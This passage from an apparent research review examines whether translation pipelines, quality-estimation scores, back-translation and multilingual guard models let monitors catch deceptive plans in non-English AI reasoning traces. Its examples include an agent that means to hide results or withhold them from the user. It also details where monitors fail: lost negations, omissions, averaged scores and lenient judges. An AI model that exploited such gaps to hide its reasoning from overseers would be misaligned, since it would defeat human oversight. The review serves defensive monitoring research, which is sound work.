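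Omissions are hard to detect from a translation's format or length. In the Pali experiment, the models had to return each passage under its own label, and all four returned all 1,700. The omissions were inside passages that seemed complete. Average length was no guide either, as Grok's translations were about 6% longer than the human ones and Gemini's were about 6% shorter. Automatic quality scores may not help much. *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (2025) found that two recent metrics had limited sensitivity to sentences removed from a translation.

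A more direct check is to match the words of the source and its translation and look for source words without a counterpart. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2026) tested this on omissions that professional translators had marked in the output of systems from the 2024 WMT contest. On whole documents, the best method separated omitted words from the rest with an AUC of 0.87 for English to German and 0.79 for Japanese to Chinese. The method is too inaccurate to prove an omission, but an operator could use it to choose which original passages to show the monitor alongside the translation.

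Comparing several translators may also help. Metzger and colleagues found serious errors in 150 passages, and in 132 of them the judges had marked only one model's translation as seriously wrong. This is more encouraging than the evidence that language models tend to make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. However, the judges did not see every model's version of each passage, so they could have missed some shared errors. Grok's many omissions also account for much of the pattern.

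### Long and mixed-language traces

Long input makes omission more likely. In *Source-primed Multi-turn Conversation Helps Large Language Models Translate Documents* (2025), translations of the ten longest documents were clearly shorter than the human references when the model translated each document all at once. Translating segment by segment reduced the gap. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Doc2FRC* that whole-document translation also repeats phrases and gets worse as the text gets longer.

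Splitting a trace into smaller pieces helps prevent skipped sentences, but it can remove the context needed to identify an omitted subject. Pieces of moderate length seem to be a good compromise. *DocHPLT* (2025) trained models on single sentences, groups of two, five and ten sentences, and whole documents, and groups of ten almost always gave the best translations. The *Doc2FRC* method divides a text into pieces of 256 to 512 tokens and avoids leaving a short fragment at the end.

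Splitting a text into pieces may help less when translating into English, the direction a monitoring pipeline would use. *Doc2FRC* tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, without further training, on translating talks. For translation out of English, splitting the talks raised the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 25.9 to 30.0. For translation into English, the model scored 35.5 on whole talks and 35.4 on pieces. But BLEU measures overall similarity, so the score could stay the same even if splitting prevented a few important omissions.

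A pipeline can also keep the context while translating one segment at a time. In the source-primed method, the model first receives the full document and then translates each segment in the same conversation. This should suit traces in Chinese or Japanese, where the sentence that names the user may come well before the one that describes the plan. It would take a lot of compute for a trace of tens of thousands of tokens, so the operator might have to give the model only the few pages before each segment.

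No study appears to have measured omissions in mixed-language traces. A translator given a mostly English trace might return it unchanged, leaving the monitor to read the Chinese phrases itself. Worse, it might drop those phrases to make the English smoother. A simple safeguard is to search the output for leftover Chinese characters and check that new English text appears wherever the original had Chinese. This wouldn't work for Spanish, which uses the same alphabet as English.

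## Can automatic quality scores find the damaged translations?

Quality estimation (QE), the pipeline's optional scoring step, is useful only if low scores point to damage such as lost negations and skipped sentences. Current QE models are fairly good at telling a usable translation from a broken one. They are much less reliable when a fluent sentence has one wrong or missing word, and one such error is enough to hide a statement like *no pienso decírselo* ("I don't intend to tell them").

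### How the scores work

Most QE models learn from human ratings of earlier translations. They read a source text and its translation and predict the rating a person would give. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) describes the two rating methods behind that year's WMT results. In error span annotation (ESA), raters mark the errors, then choose a score from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"). In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), raters mark each error's severity, and the translation generally loses one point for a minor error and five for a major one.

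Four QE methods recur in the research:

- COMETKiwi uses a multilingual text encoder to read both texts and returns a number from 0 to 1. The 2022 version combines two models, one of which also learned to label individual words as good or bad.
- MetricX predicts an error score from 0 (best) to 25. The 2025 version starts from Google's Gemma 3 language model, which its developers fine-tuned on WMT ratings from 2015 to 2023.
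- xCOMET gives an overall score and also marks the words it treats as errors, grading each one minor, major or critical.
- GEMBA-MQM relies on a prompt and needs no training on ratings. The prompt shows GPT-4 three worked examples and asks it to mark the errors in a new translation.

The ratings limit what the trained models can learn about negation. COMETKiwi's training data includes WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019, and Hossain and colleagues found negation in only 9.6% to 20% of the source sentences from 2018 and 2019, compared with 27% to 30% in conversation transcripts. If 15% of sentences contain a negation and systems mistranslate it in 7.5% of those, the rate Hossain and colleagues found for German, only about one rated translation in 90 contains a negation error.

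Even a score that perfectly predicted human ratings would not be quite right for monitoring, because MQM deducts five points for a major error whether it reverses the agent's plan or garbles a file name. It deducts the same total for five minor style errors.

### Tests with planted errors

Researchers test these scores with challenge sets. Each example has a source sentence, a good translation and an incorrect one, and the score should be higher for the good one. *ACES*, which includes the "could end" and "will end" pair, has 36,476 examples covering 68 kinds of error and 146 language pairs. To create omissions, its compilers deleted a phrase from the source, translated both versions, and used the shorter translation as the incorrect one. The results read naturally. For example, one omits "to interesting cities on the Danube" from a sentence about cruises but is still grammatical.

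The measure for each kind of error is

τ = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant)

where a pair is concordant if the good translation gets the higher score, and discordant if it gets the same score or a lower one. A QE model that is right on 80% of pairs has a τ of 0.60.

In 2023, *ACES* compared 33 scoring methods, some of which used no human reference translation. COMETKiwi, which uses no reference, was one of the two best overall and scored higher than every method that used one. But no method led in every error category, and newer versions of a method were often better on some errors and worse on others. The hardest categories included added content, translations that were too vague, and output in the wrong language.

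Older scores did badly on negation. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, give an example in which BLEURT-20, which scores a translation by comparing it with a human reference, gave 0.67 out of 1 to a sentence with the opposite meaning. On a benchmark of planted errors, BLEURT-20's sensitivity was 0.15 for changed negations and 0.81 for a completely unrelated translation. Anschütz and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller BLEURT model on about 62,000 examples, mostly negated and paraphrased sentences. The fine-tuned model's sensitivity was 0.93 for negation but only 0.09 for a missing verb, so training against one kind of error doesn't necessarily help with others.

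*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) provides more recent, though indirect, evidence on reversed meanings. Kim, Park and Kim left the translation unchanged and planted seven kinds of error in the human reference: typos, text copied from the source, a reference in the wrong language, a neighboring sentence in place of the right one, an extra sentence, reversed polarity and swapped names. The results apply only to scores that use the reference, since reference-free scores can't react to these errors.

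When the reference's polarity was reversed, the reference-based version of xCOMET scored the translation higher against the faulty reference in 7% of cases, and MetricX-24 did so in 4%. When names were swapped, they did so in 27% and 23% of cases. The scores therefore usually changed in the right direction when polarity was reversed, but not by much. xCOMET's score dropped by an average of 0.07 for reversed polarity, compared with 0.46 when a neighboring sentence replaced the reference. A quality estimation (QE) model has to detect the same contradiction across two languages, which is probably harder.

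*Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project on translation for 1,600 languages, manually compared automatic scores with human judgments. The two mostly agreed when a translation meant the opposite of its source or contained an obvious hallucination. But when a single key word was wrong, the scores were often too high because almost everything else in the sentence was right. A dropped *no* could fall into either group, since it reverses the meaning of a sentence by changing one word.

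Quality scores also have trouble with omissions. On HalOmi, a benchmark of hallucinations and omissions, *M^2PO* (2025) found that the largest COMETKiwi model did 11.6 points worse and xCOMET 10.8 points worse when the test included partial omissions. A measure based on a prompted language model lost only 0.5 points when the test included partial errors, but that result was for hallucinations, not omissions. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) tested translation into English, the direction a monitoring pipeline needs. MetricX-24 did best, but sensitivity to omissions and to substitutions that changed the meaning was inconsistent across scores.

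A score can also take the source as input but make little use of it. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) tested three scores that take both the source and a reference as input. They used 6,902 good translations from *ACES* and replaced either the source or the reference with an unrelated sentence.

| Score | Original inputs | Unrelated source | Unrelated reference |
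|---|---|---|---|
| COMET (higher is better) | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| xCOMET-XXL (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| MetricX-24 (lower is better) | 3.2 | 12.5 | 15.6 |

COMET, a relative of COMETKiwi, gave scores that hardly changed when the translation was unrelated to the source. Gain and colleagues argue that adequacy should be judged against the source, and that reference-free QE should be the first choice instead of a fallback. A monitoring pipeline has no reference translations anyway, but its operator could run a similar test by pairing each translation with an unrelated passage of the trace. If the QE score barely changes, it is unlikely to reflect a missing *no*.

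Challenge sets make the task easier than it would be in a pipeline, because they supply a good translation for comparison. Suppose the correct English version of a sentence scores 0.80 and the version with a lost negation scores 0.78. A metric that ranked every such pair in the correct order would have a τ of 1. But if sound translations of other passages score 0.70, any threshold that flags the damaged sentence will flag them too.

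### Scores on real translations

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when QE scores are used to make decisions without human references. The team needed substitutes for missing reference translations at WMT26, so they had seven models translate 3,277 documents under various prompts and used MetricX-24 and COMETKiwi to pick the best version of each.

The language detector flagged 154 of the winners as being in the wrong language, though nine of those were false alarms in which it mistook Indonesian for Malay. Of 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. xCOMET did not expose the problem either, because it tended to mark few errors in fluent text, even when the text was in the wrong language. When Kanojia and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score of any candidate that the detector placed in the wrong language, the number flagged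 fell to zero.

This is a narrow failure involving whole documents in the wrong language, and none of the 16 language pairs had English as the target. The closest equivalent in a monitoring pipeline would be a translator that leaves Spanish sentences untranslated. Checking the language of the output is a safer way to find those sentences than using a quality score.

Kanojia and colleagues also compared the three scores with human ratings of 25,824 translations from WMT25. The scores agreed with human raters about which of two translations was better only 56% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When only the best translation of each paragraph was included, the correlation with human ratings was 0.50 for MetricX, 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for COMETKiwi. This matters because current translators mostly produce good translations, and a pipeline has to find the errors that remain.

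Using marked errors instead of an overall score doesn't solve the problem. xCOMET marked 6.8 errors per paragraph, whereas human raters marked 0.7, and it often labeled minor errors as major or critical. An operator who retranslated every passage with a marked error would retranslate most of the trace.

Automatic scores look even weaker beside a control that Lavie and colleagues included, which is given only the translation. It can assess fluency but can't detect a dropped negation. The researchers measured how often each score ranked translations of the same text in the same order as human raters, adjusting for ties. Over 14 language pairs, the control's accuracy was 49.4%, slightly above COMETKiwi's 48.4%. GEMBA-v2, an updated version of the prompted method, reached 53.3%, and the reference-free version of MetricX-25 reached 52.4%. Much of these scores' accuracy may therefore come from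 assessing fluency.

Lavie and colleagues also ran something close to a test of QE as a filter. They defined a translation as catastrophic if its human rating was below 10 out of 100, and for each score they used the threshold that produced the highest F1. The table shows the results for translation from English into four languages.

| Rater | Egyptian Arabic | Serbian | Icelandic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
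| Second human rater | 98% | 86% | 46% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 84% | 74% | 54% | 15% |
| COMETKiwi | 84% | 55% | 41% | 13% |
| MetricX-25, reference-free | 77% | 51% | 45% | 13% |
| GEMBA-v2 | 76% | 29% | 47% | 14% |
| Control that reads only the source | 76% | 8% | 26% | 13% |

The high Arabic F1 scores are misleading. A rater that flags every translation has perfect recall, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of translations that are catastrophic. If p is 61%, that gives 76%, which is what both GEMBA-v2 and a control that never reads the translation scored. In Russian, where catastrophic translations were presumably much rarer, neither COMETKiwi nor the second human rater did better than the control. The low Russian scores partly reflect disagreement between people about which translations deserve the lowest ratings.

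Many of the Arabic and Serbian failures were in the wrong dialect or script, which should be easier to notice than a lost negation. Lavie and colleagues also chose their thresholds using the same translations that they then tested. An operator would have to set a threshold in advance, for text that looks unlike anything in the training data. WMT25 drew on news, short stories, speech and social media, and trained scores tend to do worse in unfamiliar domains. Reasoning traces also have no established benchmark, while most QE research relies on modern language pairs that do have one, as *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) points out.

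For 2026, WMT (2026) added a task in which systems predict whether a translated segment is free of errors, the same judgment a monitoring pipeline would need. Because one class is likely to be much larger than the other, WMT ranks systems by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which gives no credit for always choosing the more common answer. The task is stricter than monitoring requires, since a clumsy phrase counts as an error even if the agent's plan is intact. As in the 2025 contest, none of the task's 21 language pairs has English as the target language.

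### Using a score as a gate

A quality gate sends the lowest-scoring segments to a human or a second translator and lets the rest through. Whether this helps depends on how many of the damaging errors are in those segments, which is hard to infer from a score's correlation with human ratings.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A translator produces 10,000 segments, and 100 of them reverse the meaning of the source. The QE scores of the other segments follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and their correlation with human ratings is 0.80, far higher than the correlations in the WMT25 comparison. Human ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points. A reversal lowers the human rating by 50 points but the QE score by only 0.05, a little less than the drop in xCOMET's score for reversed polarity.

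Over all 10,000 segments, the correlation is still 0.77, because only 1% of them are affected. The gate, however, performs badly.

| Segments sent for checking | Reversed segments among them (of 100) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 12 |
| 20% | 36 |
| 50% | 69 |
| 78% | 90 |

The operator would have to check 78% of the segments to catch 90 of the 100 reversals, so it would be simpler to check every segment.

If a better QE model lowered the score by 0.20 for a reversal and was otherwise the same, checking 5% of the segments would catch 62 reversals instead of 12. The overall correlation would rise only from 0.77 to 0.81, so an operator comparing the two models by correlation might think they were nearly interchangeable.

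The effect on monitoring can be estimated with the earlier model, in which s is the share of traces whose incriminating content survives translation. The estimate assumes that s starts at 0.90, that all the damage lowers QE scores in the same way, and that the second translator repairs everything it receives. With the weaker QE model, checking 5% of segments raises s to about 0.91, and the pipeline catches nine more of every 1,000 deceptive episodes. With the better QE model, s rises to 0.96 and the pipeline catches about 44 more. In practice the second translator would repeat some of the first one's mistakes, so the gains would be smaller.

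### Averages over long traces

Averaging makes the problem worse. *In the Blind* scores a document by averaging the scores of its parts. Suppose a trace has 200 segments that score as in the example, and the weaker QE model lowers the score of the one segment with a reversed plan by 0.05. The trace's average then falls by only 0.00025. If segment scores vary independently, the averages of traces with no reversals have a standard deviation of about 0.007, which is far larger than that drop. A gate that checked the lowest-scoring 5% of traces would catch 5.4% of those with a reversed plan, barely more than the 5% expected from random selection.

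Even if the score for that segment fell to zero, the gate would catch only 14% of such traces. Using each trace's lowest segment score doesn't help either. With 200 segments, nearly every trace has at least one in the bottom 5%, and a drop of 0.05 would almost never push a segment below a threshold low enough to spare most harmless traces.

So the gate should work on segments and send any suspicious passage for checking, whatever the rest of the trace looks like. SEGALE-QE, a WMT25 entry, shows how this could work for omissions. It splits a long text into sentences and matches each source sentence with its translation. If the translator skipped or invented a sentence, SEGALE-QE gives it the worst possible MetricX score, 25, and then averages the results. A monitoring pipeline could use the same method without the averaging, and show the monitor every source sentence that has no match.

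An operator can also choose which passages to check by subject. Sentences about telling the user, hiding a result or deleting a test are worth checking even when their translations score well, and they are a small fraction of the segments in a long trace.

### Back-translation

Back-translation means translating the English back into the original language and comparing the result with the source. If the first translator dropped the *no* and wrote "I intend to tell the user", a second translator would produce something like *Pienso decírselo al usuario*. That sentence means the opposite of the Spanish source, and comparing two Spanish sentences is easier than comparing Spanish with English. Back-translation should also reveal a skipped sentence, because nothing in the new Spanish text would correspond to it.

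Back-translation fails when the right and wrong readings share the same original wording. Suppose *El servidor estará caído*, meant as a guess that the server is down, is mistranslated as "The server will be down". Translating that back into Spanish gives the original sentence exactly. The Japanese phrase *yūzā ni wa iwanai* has the same problem, since "I won't tell the user" and "I don't tell users" can both lead back to it. Back-translation should therefore be better at finding lost words than misread tenses, intentions or missing subjects.

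Requiring the back-translation to match the original exactly is too strict, because a sound translation often comes back in different words. A similarity score from a text encoder may be too lenient, because some encoders give a sentence and its negation similar representations. These examples show which errors back-translation can reveal, but not how often it would reveal them in real traces.

### Agreement between translators

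An operator could have two models translate the trace and check the passages where they disagree. This looked promising for the Pali translations, where the judges usually marked only one model's version as seriously wrong.

But Kanojia and colleagues found that agreement between translations could be misleading. They took the three candidates with the best QE scores for each document and chose the one that most resembled the other two. This reduced the number of documents in the wrong language from 154 to 87. In the remaining cases, several models may have produced the same wrong language, which would have made those translations more likely to be chosen. A lost negation could go undetected in the same way if the same sentence is difficult for both translators.

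Disagreement between translations is still useful when it occurs. If one translation reads "I intend to tell the user" and the other reads "I do not intend to tell the user", the operator doesn't have to decide which is right before acting, because the pipeline can give the monitor both versions along with the original.

### Asking about polarity

A pipeline can use a language model to check whether a particular part of the meaning survived translation, as Nguyen and colleagues did in their negation experiments. They used COMETKiwi only to measure general quality, because earlier research had found that such scores handle polarity poorly. They had GPT-5.6-Terra label the main clause of each translation as affirmative or negated. The model could also label the clause as missing or its polarity as unclear, and both labels counted as failures.

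In their experiment, the researchers already knew the polarity of each source sentence. A pipeline would have to label the polarity of both the Spanish and the English, preferably in separate prompts so that one answer doesn't influence the other, and then compare the labels. It would also have to label every clause, because the Spanish agent's sentence has three negations and a single label for the whole sentence could miss the loss of the second.

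Searching for the word "not" takes less compute but is much less precise, and it raised many false alarms in Nguyen and colleagues' translations from Chinese. A pipeline could search first and ask a language model only when the expected word is missing. That would have meant 49 questions for their 600 sentences, although the search might miss a lost negation if the sentence had two and only one survived translation.

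Similar questions could cover the other errors. An operator could ask a model who intends to act, whether the speaker has decided to act or is only considering it, and how certain the speaker is. These questions are narrow, but answering them about the Spanish text requires a model that reads Spanish well. An operator who has such a model could also ask it directly whether the agent is planning to mislead the user.

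## Guard models and judges that read other languages directly

Translating first can help only if the monitor reads the original language less well than English. No published study appears to have measured that difference on deceptive reasoning traces. The closest evidence comes from tests of guard models, which are classifiers trained to label prompts, traces, responses or agent actions as safe or unsafe, and of general language models that judge what other models wrote or did. Most of these tests concern harmful content, such as instructions for a crime. They show how well a monitor handles a language, but a guard model that recognizes instructions for making a weapon in Chinese might still miss a plan not to report failed tests.

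### Guards tested on reasoning traces

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) tested 18 guards on reasoning traces as well as on prompts and final responses. The 1,993 prompts were in English and Chinese. The unsafe ones came from a collection of safety tests and the safe ones from real chatbot conversations. Two small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, answered the prompts, as did a modified version of each that rarely refuses. This produced 5,000 sets of prompt, trace and response. Some traces were unsafe even though the response was safe. For instance, when a user asked how to get mace past airport security, one model's trace described ways of hiding it, but the model then refused to help.

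The table shows F1 scores for seven of the guards. The last two columns split the traces by the language of the prompt.

| Guard | Prompts | Responses | All traces | Traces, English prompts | Traces, Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.3% | 86.1% | 84.3% | 82.8% | 88.5% |
| PolyGuard 8B | 91.2% | 84.2% | 82.6% | 81.0% | 87.4% |
| GPTSafeGuard 20B | 87.0% | 81.4% | 79.6% | 78.0% | 84.1% |
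| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4% | 83.6% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 81.1% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 69.9% | 59.6% | 59.0% | 61.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 60.5% | 57.9% | 59.0% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66.5% | 62.9% | 50.7% | 50.5% | 51.5% |

The 18 guards found traces hardest to judge, with F1 averaging 66.3%, compared with 70.5% on responses and 75.8% on prompts. Comparing traces with responses is fairer than comparing them with prompts, because F1 tends to rise with the share of unsafe items. That share was 46% for traces, 45% for responses and 57% for prompts. A guard's good score on prompts can be a poor predictor of its score on traces, as it was for WildGuard.

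YuFeng-XGuard, from Alibaba, did best on traces. It caught 86% of the unsafe ones but also flagged 16% of the safe ones. If one trace in 1,000 were unsafe, only about 0.5% of the traces it flagged would be unsafe.

Three of the guards also explain their verdicts, which could help a reviewer who doesn't read the language find the relevant sentence. Wu and colleagues compared the words in each explanation with the passages the annotators had marked as evidence. On traces, the best guard's overlap score was 14.9%. Paraphrasing the evidence lowers this score, so it may understate how well the explanations identify the evidence.

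### Why the Chinese scores are higher

All 18 guards scored higher on traces when the prompt was in Chinese, which is surprising if guards are expected to be weaker outside English. However, the two sets of traces are not comparable, because Wu and colleagues sampled the English and Chinese prompts separately, so they are not translations of each other. They also don't state which language the traces are in. Reasoning models often switch to English, so some of the "Chinese" traces may be in English. Each guard also received the prompt together with the trace, so it could have based its judgment on the prompt.

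A difference in the share of unsafe traces could explain the gap by itself. If 42% of the English-prompt traces and 64% of the Chinese-prompt traces were unsafe, YuFeng-XGuard would have an F1 of about 83% for English prompts and 88% for Chinese ones even with the same error rates in both languages. Those figures are almost the same as its real scores.

Wu and colleagues do not report the share of unsafe traces for each prompt language, but one set of results hints that the shares differ. On prompts that hid a harmful request in a code such as Base64 or a Caesar cipher, two ShieldGemma guards of different sizes had identical scores throughout, which suggests that both flagged every trace. If so, their F1 depends only on the share of unsafe traces, and the scores imply that about 37% of the traces were unsafe for coded English prompts and 53% for coded Chinese ones.

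A good guard can also perform poorly when it can't read part of its input. On the traces accompanying the coded prompts, YuFeng-XGuard's F1 fell to 38.9% and PolyGuard's to 15.3%, whereas flagging everything would have scored about 55%.

The labels may also contain errors. Three language models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-Plus and Kimi-K2.5) labeled each item by majority vote. Human annotators rechecked 1,000 cases and agreed with the labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is good agreement, but Wu and colleagues do not break it down by language. The three best guards on traces are all built on Qwen models, and if they share some of Qwen3.5-Plus's mistakes, the benchmark may count those mistakes as correct answers.

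*TRACE* provides no evidence that the better guards need Chinese traces translated, but it can't show that they read Chinese better than English. It also doesn't cover any low-resource languages.

### Training guards in more languages

A guard's training data makes a large difference to how well it works outside English. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, compared guards in English, Arabic, German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Japanese, Thai and Chinese. They tested an existing NVIDIA guard trained on English data and PolyGuard, which was trained on 17 languages. They also tested their own guards, which they built on the same 8-billion-parameter model as NVIDIA's guard, adding training data in the other eight languages.

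| Guard | Average F1 over eight tests | Prompts (CultureGuard test) | Responses (CultureGuard test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's English guard | 64.2% | 63.9% | 79.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 57.8% | 67.5% | 57.8% |
| PolyGuard | 83.1% | 84.9% | 80.4% |
| CultureGuard | 84.2% | 85.2% | 85.5% |

Machine-translating the English training data produced most of the improvement, raising the average from 64.2% to 81.7%. Adapting examples to local cultures, adding jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and filtering the data raised it another 2.5 points.

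The English guard trailed CultureGuard by 21 points on prompts but by less than 7 on responses. Traces resemble responses more than prompts in length and style, so the gap in monitoring traces may be closer to the smaller figure, though Joshi and colleagues did not test traces.

These scores are averages that include English, so they do not show how much performance drops from English to, say, Thai. The two multilingual guards are also closer than their ranking suggests. Each does better on prompts from its own developers' test. On PolyGuard's prompts, PolyGuard scores 84.7% and CultureGuard scores 79.3%.

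A guard doesn't necessarily need training data in every language it will read. Joshi and colleagues trained versions of a guard on different numbers of languages and tested them on 17. Going from two training languages to four raised F1 on CultureGuard prompts from 79.1% to 84.3%, and going from four to twelve added only one point. But the languages left out of training, such as Czech, Danish and Russian, have far more text available than Swahili or Telugu.

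One filter in the pipeline uses back-translation. An English guard labels both the original English example and the back-translated version, and the pipeline discards the example if the labels differ. Because the filter compares safety labels instead of wording, it tolerates harmless rephrasing, but it would also miss a lost negation that left the label unchanged.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes guard models trained on data in 46 languages. The developers included both safe and unsafe training examples in every language so that the guards would not treat a foreign language as suspicious in itself. The smaller guard, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 90.9% on seven prompt benchmarks. Those benchmarks are largely in English, and this release classifies only prompts, so the result is weak evidence of how well the guard would read non-English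 reasoning traces.

### Separating a hard language from a hard prompt

Poor results on a Swahili safety test might come from the language, the particular examples, or a bad translation of them. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate these causes. The study tested whether models respond safely to harmful requests, not whether guards detect them, but the method could apply to monitors too.

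They used 315 prompts in ten languages and 61 model configurations, meaning models at particular sampling settings, and collected ten responses in each case. Their statistical model comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of a question:

P(safe) = σ(α_i × [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero. The other symbols are:

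- θ_j is the general safety of model j, and δ_jL is an adjustment for that model in language L.
- β_i is the difficulty of prompt i in English.
- γ_L is the extra difficulty of language L across all prompts.
- τ_iL is the extra difficulty of prompt i in language L in particular.
- α_i measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. If α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 0.5, the model responds safely in English 82% of the time. In a language that adds a general difficulty γ of 0.5, the rate falls to 73%. If this prompt also has a τ of 1 in that language, the rate falls to 50%. Someone comparing only the raw rates would attribute the whole drop to the language, although most of it is specific to this prompt.

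The failure rate was highest in English in 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 from the Grok family and all four from DeepSeek, so models were not consistently less safe outside English. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok seemed safer in other languages only because it had misunderstood the requests, but misunderstandings accounted for just 2.2% of responses. In low-resource languages, the same model more often refused a prompt in some attempts and complied in others.

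Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but it accounted for some of the extreme cases. The 50 highest values included six severe mistranslations, one of which turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car".

Anyone who tests a monitor on translated traces faces the same problem. If a researcher translates an English trace into Thai and the translation omits the incriminating sentence, the monitor's failure to flag the trace looks like a poor understanding of Thai. No study appears to have applied the method to monitors, which would mean replacing the models with monitors and the prompts with traces.

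### A foreign request with an English trace

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, isolated the effect of language more directly. They took 1,220 agent steps, such as sending an email or a payment, that were already labeled safe or unsafe. Each came with the user's request, the agent's earlier reasoning and actions, and the action it was about to take. They translated only the request, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and left the reasoning trace in English. They then ran 19 guards on the steps.

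The table gives results for six guards. Changes are in percentage points relative to the English request.

| Guard | Recall, English request | False positives, English request | Change in recall: German / Amharic | Change in false positives: German / Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.7% | 1.2% | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 7.2% | −0.2 / not tested | −0.1 / not tested |
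| Qwen 3.8 27B | 100% | 35.0% | 0.0 / 0.0 | −1.0 / +0.2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 97.7% | 33.8% | 0.0 / +1.7 | +4.7 / +5.0 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | 89.2% | 7.1% | −2.6 / +0.3 | +3.6 / +1.8 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.0% | 17.2% | −3.1 / −7.4 | −0.7 / −1.4 |

Frontier guards' error rates shifted by at most about one point. Only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters had statistically significant losses of recall, and Nemotron Nano 9B lost the most, 7.4 points in Amharic. Open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters kept their recall, but several flagged more of the safe steps.

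Gemini's verdicts also stayed the same in all 3,660 comparisons when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request altogether. The English trace and actions evidently contained everything it needed, so its perfect stability does not measure how well it reads Amharic. The high recall of some mid-sized guards may also hide poor comprehension, because a guard that flags a third of all safe steps can misread a lot and still catch every unsafe step.

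Translating a request can also change a guard's individual verdicts without much change in its overall error rate. Translating the English request into Swahili altered 12.1% of the verdicts of ShieldAgent, a 7-billion-parameter guard built for agents, whereas adding extra spaces to the English altered 1.6%. Across the nine usable guards below 13 billion parameters, translation altered more verdicts than extra spaces did, by an average that rose from 1.5 percentage points in French to 4.4 in Amharic. Rewording the request in English had less effect than translating it.

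The changes were also concentrated in a few requests. For a request for a hotel recommendation in Paris, TS-Guard blocked 12% of the steps before translation into Turkish and 92% after. The benchmark has only 58 different requests, so a few such cases can move an average considerably.

Models often reason in English whatever the user's language, so the results apply to many traces that a pipeline would never need to translate. They are much less informative about traces written in Amharic, where the guard would have to find the evidence in Amharic.

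### Model judges compared with people

Government AI safety institutes have run two joint tests that compare model judges with human annotators. The more recent one, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), gave two agents 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, and ran them in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Two judge models and human annotators then decided whether each agent had behaved safely. The judge models saw the full transcript, including the reasoning before each tool call, so this is one of the closest available tests of direct monitoring.

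One judge, a large closed model, disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language. The other, a smaller open model whose developer lists only English as supported, disagreed in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Each judge disagreed with the humans in at least 15% of cases even in its best language, so the task itself accounts for much of the difficulty.

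The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, which would lower a monitor's recall. In one case, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges considered the task harmless. In another, a judge noted that the agent had begun a harmful task but still classified the result as an outright refusal. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the humans.

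Disagreement does not necessarily mean error, since human annotators also differed over borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Faulty translations of the tasks and tools also caused some failures. One agent often did not answer in the language of the task. On Telugu tasks it answered in Telugu only about half the time, so some of the "Telugu" transcripts were partly in another language.

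An earlier exercise tested chat responses instead of agents. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that a model judge disagreed with humans in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. The rate was no more than 5% in the remaining four languages, which included English and Kiswahili. The usual cause was a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. The judge often accepted the warning at face value.

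A monitor could make a similar mistake with a trace in which the agent says hiding a result would be wrong and then hides it.

Researchers often skip this kind of human check in the languages where they need it most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language, though sometimes only in English. Eight did no check at all, including three that judged text in low-resource languages. Nearly half of the 33 used judge models from a single family.

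### Size, language and task

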